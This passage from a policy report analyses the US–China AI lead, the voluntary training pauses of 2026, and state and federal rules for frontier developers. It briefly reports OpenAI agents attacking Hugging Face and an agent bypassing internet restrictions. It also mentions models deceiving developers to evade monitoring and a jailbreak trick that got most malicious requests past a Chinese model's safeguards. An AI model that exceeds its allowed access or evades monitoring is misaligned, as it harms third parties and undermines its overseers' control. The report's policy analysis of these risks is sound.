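| 0.5 | 2 months | 10 months |
| 0.75 | 3.5 months | 20 months |

The first row matches the common intuition that China would carry on and take the lead. In the other rows, the leader can delay for longer than its lead without being overtaken. The calculation probably overstates the leader's advantage when the delay is long, because it treats *f* as constant. A follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy, and one that expects the leader to pause for a year has good reason to do more research of its own.

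### How far behind Chinese developers are

Most estimates put Chinese models between three months and a year behind American ones. Researchers usually measure the gap by counting the months between an American model first reaching a benchmark score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, did this with an index that combines many benchmarks. It reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap at about six to seven months.

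Anthropic's figures are harder to check. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), published in May, put American models "at least several months" ahead and called the estimates uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that the gap was generally six to 12 months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports him as saying, in the same remark, that American developers are rarely *more* than six to 12 months ahead, which would make the figure an upper limit.

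*AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, predicted a smaller gap of three to six months through 2028, based on computing hardware. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%. But many companies share the American chips, and the forecasters assumed that China would gather 10% of the world's computing power into one national project, while the leading American company would have 15–20%. The predicted gap therefore depends on China concentrating its computing power as they expected.

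In some older comparisons, the gap in scores had almost closed. Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. But two models that both approach full marks on a test will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work. Differences in scores are also a poor measure of how many months the weaker developer needs to catch up.

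These measurements mostly compare models that the public can use. If a developer finishes a model in February and releases it in June, its internal lead is larger than outsiders can measure. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, though they gain less from waiting if they are trying to win customers from the leader.

The five-month lead in the table is therefore towards the lower end of current estimates. If the lead were seven months, a six-month delay would still leave a one-month lead, even if Chinese developers copied nothing.

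### How much Chinese developers copy

No one has published a measurement of *f*. The dispute about it centres on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts and collecting its models' answers. It quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves companies from building their own supply of training data. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

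Anthropic is an interested party because it sells the models it says others copy and wants the US government to act against those developers. Its accusation nevertheless weakens a common argument against regulating companies like Anthropic. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, they will find it harder to keep up their pace when American developers slow down.

MTS Live's *America First* argues that the Chinese company Moonshot definitely borrowed something from American models for its open-weight model Kimi K3, but that this doesn't explain all of K3's abilities. Chinese teams work with less computing power and have also invented techniques that American developers now use. The evidence on how much each factor contributed is mostly social media posts, and *America First* calls the argument speculation.

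K3 shows that a Chinese company can come within months of the frontier and then publish the weights, but the same result would be expected whether the company mainly copied or mainly innovated. A better test would be to see what happens to Chinese progress when American companies stop releasing new models for a while. MTS Live proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's abilities comes from public American models, but nobody has yet produced a convincing way to do it.

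Abiri presents the January 2025 model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, as proof that clever methods can replace computing power. He says it cost $6 million to train, against roughly $100 million for American competitors' models, though he adds that the full cost was probably much higher. The AI Futures Project puts the real cost closer to $1.6 billion and says that DeepSeek had bought many chips before American export controls tightened. If that is right, DeepSeek relied less on clever methods than Abiri suggests, and it needed a lot of hardware that may be harder to buy again.

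Developers can copy without distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. Chinese developers can adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, buy similar training tasks more cheaply, read about promising methods, or obtain secrets from spies. Blocking fraudulent accounts would therefore not reduce *f* to zero. The AI Futures Project adds that ideas leak in both directions, which is one reason it doubts that either country can stay far ahead on methods alone.

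ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind now and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Following therefore saves them about seven months. The share *f* is the part of their ongoing progress that comes from copying, so it also depends on how long they took to gain those seven months. If it took two years, *f* would be about 7/24, or 29%. If it took one year, *f* would be 58%. The 0.5 used above is within this range, but both periods are guesses.

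### Whether the United States could slow down alone

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down with less risk to its lead than many people think, and might not need an agreement with China first. This conclusion holds better for some rules than for others.

A rule that limits how fast American developers build, for instance by restricting their computing power or how much they let AI automate their research, would reduce their lead over foreign competitors. But a large cut in computing power would reduce it less than the size of the cut suggests, because each improvement in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. If each step took ten times as much, a developer that gave up half its computing power would fall back by only about 0.3 of a step. China is also short of chips, partly because of American controls, which makes it harder for Chinese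 developers to catch up.

A rule can instead make developers hold finished models back for testing while they keep building the next ones. Chinese developers would then have fewer new models to learn from, and the American lead might even grow. With *f* at 0.5, a six-month hold on releases would widen the gap between the best models in each country's laboratories from five months to eight. For customers, the American lead would shrink to two months, because the released American models would be six months older. That might alarm politicians who judge the race by released models.

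A rule that holds back releases does not stop capabilities from growing inside the company, where staff may already use the model and thieves may try to steal it. It therefore helps most against misuse by customers and least against dangers that arise during development. It would also cost American companies sales, although ChinaTalk does not expect all the lost revenue to go to Chinese competitors.

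In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in AI capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He accepted that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does in the ways that matter. In particular, he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If he is right, progress would not return to its pace before the rule even if the United States lost its lead.

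Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asks how large the American lead would have to be before Washington felt able to regulate. People she met there told her that the United States should first get further ahead, but none could say how far was enough. She thinks American anxiety centers on Chinese advantages that matter little for frontier models, so a wider lead might not reduce it, and "get ahead first" could remain a reason for delay indefinitely. Her objection also applies to Anthropic's plan. Anthropic argues, in line with the race model, that a close race would discourage safety work. It wants policies that could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but someone would still have to decide to use some of that time for caution.

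The strongest disagreement is about how much time safety requires. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Because the American lead is much shorter than the time needed, he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

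The lead formula supports his point. A five-year delay would fit within a seven-month lead only if *f* were at least 0.88. It would also have to stay that high for five years in which Chinese developers had no new American models to copy, which is hard to believe. A national rule can provide months for tests and better security, and perhaps a year or more if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, but it is poorly suited to providing a decade.

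Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for other countries, even though only an international measure could last long enough. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and the United States would then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

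### Abiri's reply to the competitiveness argument

Most politicians who invoke China are arguing against measures much weaker than a pause. Abiri says their case for removing safety rules depends on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer on balance.

He doubts that leads last because capabilities spread quickly. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, yet the gap between their models on benchmarks narrowed. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Capabilities also spread because researchers change jobs and many companies publish their models. A country that gives up safety rules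 for speed therefore keeps the added risk after it has lost most of the advantage.

The argument is sound against anyone who expects deregulation to produce permanent dominance. It is weaker against someone who wants to maintain a lead of several months year after year, which is roughly what American companies are doing, according to Epoch AI's figures. Rapid copying also supports Koonin's argument that no country acting alone can limit which capabilities exist. Abiri and Koonin could agree on the speed of copying and still disagree on whether a delay of some months is worth having.

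On the second assumption, Abiri argues that well-designed rules can make companies faster. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. In Britain, financial firms that tested products in a supervised "sandbox" got authorisation 40% faster than usual and later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. He also gives a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank banking law, which he says raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

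These examples show that predictable procedures and well-funded regulators can save companies time, but none of them is evidence of how a rule affects frontier training. Firms that completed the sandbox may also have been more promising from the start. The argument works best for requirements such as testing, record-keeping and security, which need not slow training much. It doesn't work for a speed limit, which is meant to slow developers down.

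Abiri argues more convincingly that Chinese developers do face rules. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and follow "core socialist values". Baidu, the search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed their assessment. Once the paperwork became standard, according to Abiri, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. Regulators approved more than 40 models in the six months to January 2024, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

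Chinese companies therefore bear some of the regulatory burdens that American companies say would put them behind. But the Chinese measures apply to services for the public, so a developer can train a model and use it in-house without following them. Regulators also dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks their leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Much of what remains concerns political content, so a company can satisfy the censors without doing much to stop its models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a US government test that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

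Abiri's remaining objection is that a country that wins the race without safeguards may end up less secure. Its adversaries get the same capabilities a little later, while it has dismantled its own defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems nobody can control. In the race model, too, a leader can win and still cause the disaster. A government therefore cannot judge a safety rule only by its effect on the country's lead, although neither argument proves that every such rule does more good than harm.

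### The voluntary pauses of 2026

Two American companies slowed parts of their work in 2026, although no law required it. OpenAI acted after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

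In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to protect its weights better and make the model behave more reliably. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

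The pause was only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, but it had brought out Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Competitors kept releasing models throughout. Bloomberg reported in *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* that DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, a few days before news of OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan website that used the releases to mock Anthropic's caution.

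Competitors carried on during the pauses, but nobody knows whether the pauses made any difference to them. A model released in August results from decisions and training months earlier, so DeepSeek and Google would very probably have released theirs anyway. Likewise, any effect of Anthropic's delay on the race would appear only when the postponed model, or a competitor's answer to it, came out in 2027. The pauses were also short and overlapped with other changes, including stricter security and new products, and there is no similar period without pauses to compare them with.

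Outsiders cannot confirm the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-offering documents of 26 October. The post takes this as a reason to believe the delay is real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but also as a sign that November's announcement was partly publicity.

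Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model gives a rough idea of how much of its lead a developer can lose by holding back a model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos from general release between February and June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. This is his own estimate, and he has a reason to stress the sacrifice. It also concerns a delayed release, so it is weak evidence of how slower training would affect competition with China.

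A company that pauses alone has to worry about competitors in its own country. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued that the industry needs common safety guidelines because a careful company will otherwise lose to a careless one. A federal law would hold back Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together, so they would no longer risk losing ground to one another, which is what made these pauses hard. They would still have to worry about Chinese developers, who are further behind.

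## Rules on the companies that build frontier models

A federal law could slow Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together, but existing American law only requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Stronger proposals would place auditors or resident evaluators inside the companies, and the strongest would let the government stop a release or a training run. None of these measures would apply to a laboratory in Beijing, although a government could learn a good deal from some of them about what foreign developers will soon be able to do.

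### Published safety plans and incident reports

American states acted before Congress did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include the same four measures. Developers write a safety framework that sets out the severe risks they look for and how they will respond, and they publish it, at least in redacted form. They also assess what dangerous things a model can do and take steps to reduce the risk.

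CSIS attributes this convergence to the same companies, academics and campaigners taking part in each negotiation. It also partly reflects what the companies would accept. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all omit this requirement.

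California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). CSIS gives 2027 for SB 53, but that is the New York law's date. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the first half of 2026. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a transparency law for the largest models.

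| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and at least $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Developers of the largest models |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
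| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | The same | Compulsory |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The fines are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold. The laws therefore rely more on embarrassment and on the risk that a false public statement will cause trouble with investors and courts.

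It is not obvious from outside which companies the laws cover, because developers seldom publish their training compute. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 FLOP, all from xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic is not in that count, but Zvi notes that it has written a compliance framework for SB 53, so it evidently expects the law to apply to it. Legally requiring developers to identify themselves gives a state better information than estimates do.

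How much the state learns from a safety framework depends on how candidly the company writes it. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote its SB 53 document alongside a separate policy, and he suspects that companies will submit one text for the law and use another for real decisions. He doesn't see how a legislator could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Companies' voluntary practice before the laws gives this worry some support. Only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, which CSIS cites.

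Incident reports should be harder to write in the abstract because they describe actual events, but SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied the weights of the imaginary San Francisco developer's best model, the developer might have nothing to report as a critical safety incident. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

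Neither duty gives California information about an accident in a Chinese laboratory. But anyone abroad can read an American company's published framework, so a foreign regulator can copy it for free and a foreign developer can learn from it which dangers to test for.

### Auditors and resident evaluators

An independent audit checks whether a developer keeps the commitments in its framework. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both required some form of audit at some stage, but legislators removed the requirement from each. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which also requires auditors to report any non-compliance they find and exposes them to penalties of their own. CSIS worries that these duties will discourage independent researchers, who are still few, from doing audits.

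A compulsory audit is only as good as its tests, and nobody has settled what these should be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, in which important duties depend on prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated. One element of the proposal is a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests frontier models. If Congress ordered audits before anyone had agreed how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological attack, two auditors acting in good faith could examine the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

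Unlike auditors, who visit a company, embedded evaluators stay there. Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI promised to match this. These evaluators could see a model months before its release, watch how staff use it in-house, and hear about near misses that never become reportable incidents. Zvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company can also send away evaluators it has invited. A law could set the terms of access and make the evaluators answer to someone other than the company.

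A government would probably learn more about developers abroad by placing evaluators inside AI companies than through any other measure that stops short of control. Outsiders cannot measure how far an American company's unreleased models are ahead of Chinese ones, but an evaluator inside the company could. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model in San Francisco can break into hospital networks without help, and that Chinese developers are about seven months behind. The government then has perhaps seven months to get hospitals to repair their software, even if no rule ever binds the Chinese developers. It would have less time if foreign developers were ahead in that skill or had stolen the model.

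### Power to stop a release or a training run

No state law lets officials halt a frontier model on the grounds that it is too dangerous. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have made developers hold back high-risk models, but legislators removed the provision. Anthropic chose on its own to keep its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, and CSIS observes that another company might have decided differently for commercial reasons.

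The FRONTIER Act would create a federal power of this kind. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk until the risk had passed. The developer could demand a rapid hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, or $3.65 billion for one violation lasting a year, which is enough to matter to a frontier developer. Wilful disobedience would be a crime. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way, which would protect developers from improvised orders.

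A power that officials can use only when catastrophe is imminent suits emergencies, but it is a poor way to set the general pace of development. Officials would have to show that a particular model was about to cause a disaster, and experts will disagree about that until quite late. Anthropic appears to have wanted a similarly high bar at one point. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft, obtained by Politico, under which the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. State laws use similar numbers to define catastrophic risk.

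Amodei's public position became stricter over the year. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that frontier models needed testing of the sort that the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse a release. His essay of 30 November sets out five principles for legislation and extends the government's power to training and in-house use, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary:

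1. Developers assess the risks every time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one in-house, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models, and the government may block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's.
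4. A significantly more capable model may not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, or longer if the authority in charge decides so.
5. The law regulates the pace of the whole industry, either by capping the computing power that goes into AI research or by stopping models that reach certain capabilities before safety measures have caught up.

The waiting period, the newest of these ideas, is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days. Without the rule, the newest model its researchers can use is between 0 and 120 days old, or 60 on average. With a 90-day wait, it is between 90 and 210 days old, or 150 on average. How much this slows the company depends on how much of the research its models do, and that share is increasing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της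 Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

If the developer is allowed to sell the model during the wait, a competitor abroad could buy access and use it for research that the developer is not yet allowed to do. Closing this gap would mean delaying release too, or policing what customers use the model for.

On the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability limits to a cap on computing power because the limits give companies a direct reason to improve safety, while a cap only slows them down. That's true if regulators can measure safety well. A cap is cruder, but an official can check it by counting chips.

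Critics object to the plan for different reasons. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI outright, thinks that slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had responded to Amodei's September plan by asking whether the industry should police itself at all, particularly when the company proposing the rules is ahead. The November essay partly addresses his concern, since most of its principles need a government to enforce them. The concern still has some force, because a leading company can pay for evaluators and endure waiting periods more easily than a challenger can.

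A stop order stops only one company's model. If a Chinese developer is seven months behind and copies little of the American developer's work, a similar model may appear in China about seven months later. The order then gives seven months of warning, plus whatever safety work the American developer does in that time. But if the danger is that the model escapes its developer's control during training, the order prevents that accident altogether, and a competitor's later training run is a separate risk.

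### Regulating the company instead of the model

All of these rules must define who has to obey them. Most state laws start from training compute, which is a property of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that coverage should instead depend on a property of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research or computing power. They have in mind the five to ten American firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on frontier systems.

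Much of their case rests on OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The model got better at mathematics and coding by taking longer on each question, rather than by using vastly more compute in training. Its small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models on such tasks and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. If capability comes increasingly from the compute used to run a model, a threshold on training compute measures the wrong thing.

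It is also unclear what counts as training compute. Developers train models partly on text that other models generate, and a legislator must decide whether to count the compute used to generate it. The same question arises for work that is repeated when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. The case is harder if a covered model invents a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a new model that falls below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that two states with the same threshold could easily answer these questions differently, and that companies would arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

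A rule on the company avoids most of these problems. It also covers risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or leaking valuable research methods. And it would still apply if the San Francisco developer trained its next model in Malaysia.

This approach can miss small developers with dangerous models, because a team that copies a frontier model cheaply, or finds a much more efficient way to train one, may spend too little to qualify. CSIS suggests borrowing the EU's solution, which lets officials designate a smaller model directly. Foreign companies are a larger gap, because Congress can write a spending threshold that includes a Chinese developer but cannot easily inspect its accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses keep some role, and they leave open which duties should apply to companies that meet the threshold.

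SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, which brings them partway to the Carnegie proposal. But revenue is a poor trait for choosing which companies to regulate. A laboratory could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a frontier model before it had a product to sell. It would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, but a threshold on spending would cover it.

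### Whether AI companies are captive in the way banks are

New York has in effect likened frontier developers to banks by placing its office for them in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Examiners of large banks work on site for long periods, read internal documents, and can demand changes without first proving in court that anyone has broken the law. Evaluators with legal powers who were embedded in AI companies would have a rather similar role. Koonin objects that AI companies, unlike banks, don't depend on a charter and can leave.

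Koonin is right that no American official can withdraw an AI company's licence to exist, but Congress could require a licence for frontier training, just as legislators chose to require charters for banks. The important question is whether companies would submit to a licence or go elsewhere, and the evidence on this is mostly against Koonin. Frontier developers depend on chips and data centres that are largely in the United States, on leases they cannot cancel, and on American banks and investors. Anthropic strengthened its ties to the country in November by listing its shares in New York. Koonin's own proposal for records open to a government body also assumes that developers will stay and cooperate.

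His argument is stronger on publishing a model's weights, because banks have no real equivalent way to escape supervision. Supervisors of AI companies would therefore need authority over the decision to publish before a company releases the weights.

Supervision can fail even when companies cannot escape the regulator. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors had decades of practice and agreed measures such as capital and liquidity. AI examiners would have less experience and fewer agreed measures, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the government is short of technical experts. Bank-style supervision of AI companies looks feasible in the United States, but a new agency would probably be bad at it for some years.

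### What Washington has done so far

After Mythos appeared, the White House briefly considered requiring government review before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only after they had "been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June 2026 instead set up a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government access to models before release. CAISI has agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The government learns about the leading American models for as long as the companies agree, but gains no power to block their release. Also in June, it suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but it used export controls to do so.

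The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary, so no court could make a company keep its commitments. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

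Binding federal rules have only been proposed. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would impose duties on frontier developers and bar state laws about AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety yet, but harmful overall because of the bar on state laws. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the bar.

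The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. The same two representatives introduced it on 23 July with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. Its duties increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards, which briefly describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and has not passed. If it has still not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

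The next Congress may be more receptive to rules on frontier developers. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate committee responsible for the subject, proposed a framework with federal safety standards and independent audits before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). But Democrats on their own will lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need and the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a presidential veto. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may respond coolly. A law on freezing training runs therefore looks unlikely soon, but one on audits and incident reports has sponsors in both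 parties.

### Whether one state can regulate for the whole country

Until Congress acts, the binding rules come from states, but in practice they affect companies and people well beyond those states. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly prepare a separate one for Illinois. If it publishes a safety framework because California requires one, people in Texas can read it too. When several states have disclosure laws, the cheapest way to comply is usually to follow the strictest one everywhere.

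The states' legal authority to regulate frontier developers is less certain. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raised most of those pigs elsewhere. California could argue by analogy that it may set conditions for models that people use in California, and it can add that several leading developers are headquartered there. New York and Illinois would find it harder to justify a rule on how a Californian company uses an unreleased model inside its own building, because nobody in either state has bought access to the model yet.

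A state rule's effect on other states also depends on the kind of duty it imposes. A requirement to publish a document places little burden on other states. If Illinois ordered a developer to stop training, however, it would be deciding for all fifty states, and Texas could not overrule it. Some supporters of state regulation accept that states should not decide everything. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who wrote a frontier AI bill in Utah, wants states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

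The federal government has resisted state AI rules, but no federal statute overrides them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, an executive order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as overridden where they conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says neither the president nor the commission can erase a state's law. Broadband Breakfast had found no court ruling on the commission's theory by late November.

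Pressure on states has worked better than litigation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate in February that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, and the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. California, New York and Illinois have kept their frontier laws so far. They are large states with Democratic governments, so the White House has less influence over them than over Utah.

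A federal law that displaces state law, known as federal pre-emption, would settle much of this, depending on its wording. The FRONTIER Act's original text would bar new state duties for developers, which covers the main subjects of all three state laws: safety disclosures, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws survive. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum. The technology industry would prefer a single national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads one of its trade groups, warned at the panel Keith reports on that inconsistent requirements could lead some services to withdraw from difficult states.

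Even a federal minimum would leave disputes over what counts as more protective. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but does not protect whistleblowers, while California allows 15 days and does protect them. If a federal law required reports within a week and did not cover whistleblowers, New York's deadline would presumably remain in force and California's would not, but a court might have to compare the laws clause by clause to decide this.

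## Conditions for selling a model in a country

California can regulate several frontier developers because they have their head offices there. The European Union has few such companies, but it has about 450 million consumers, and anyone who wants to sell them a model must meet its conditions. This market-access rule applies equally to developers in Beijing and San Francisco, so it can bind foreign competitors that an American law on American companies would miss, provided they want European customers.

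### How the rule reaches a foreign developer

The imaginary developer in San Francisco has no office, staff or data centre in Europe, but the EU's AI Act applies to it once it offers its model in the EU, even if it only sells access over the internet. It must appoint a representative in the EU who keeps its documents ready for inspection and answers regulators. If it ignored the law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could fine it and order it to take the model off the European market. Collecting the fine might be difficult if the developer had no European bank account. But the cloud companies that resell its model have European offices, and they would probably not want to keep selling it after the Commission had ordered it off the market.

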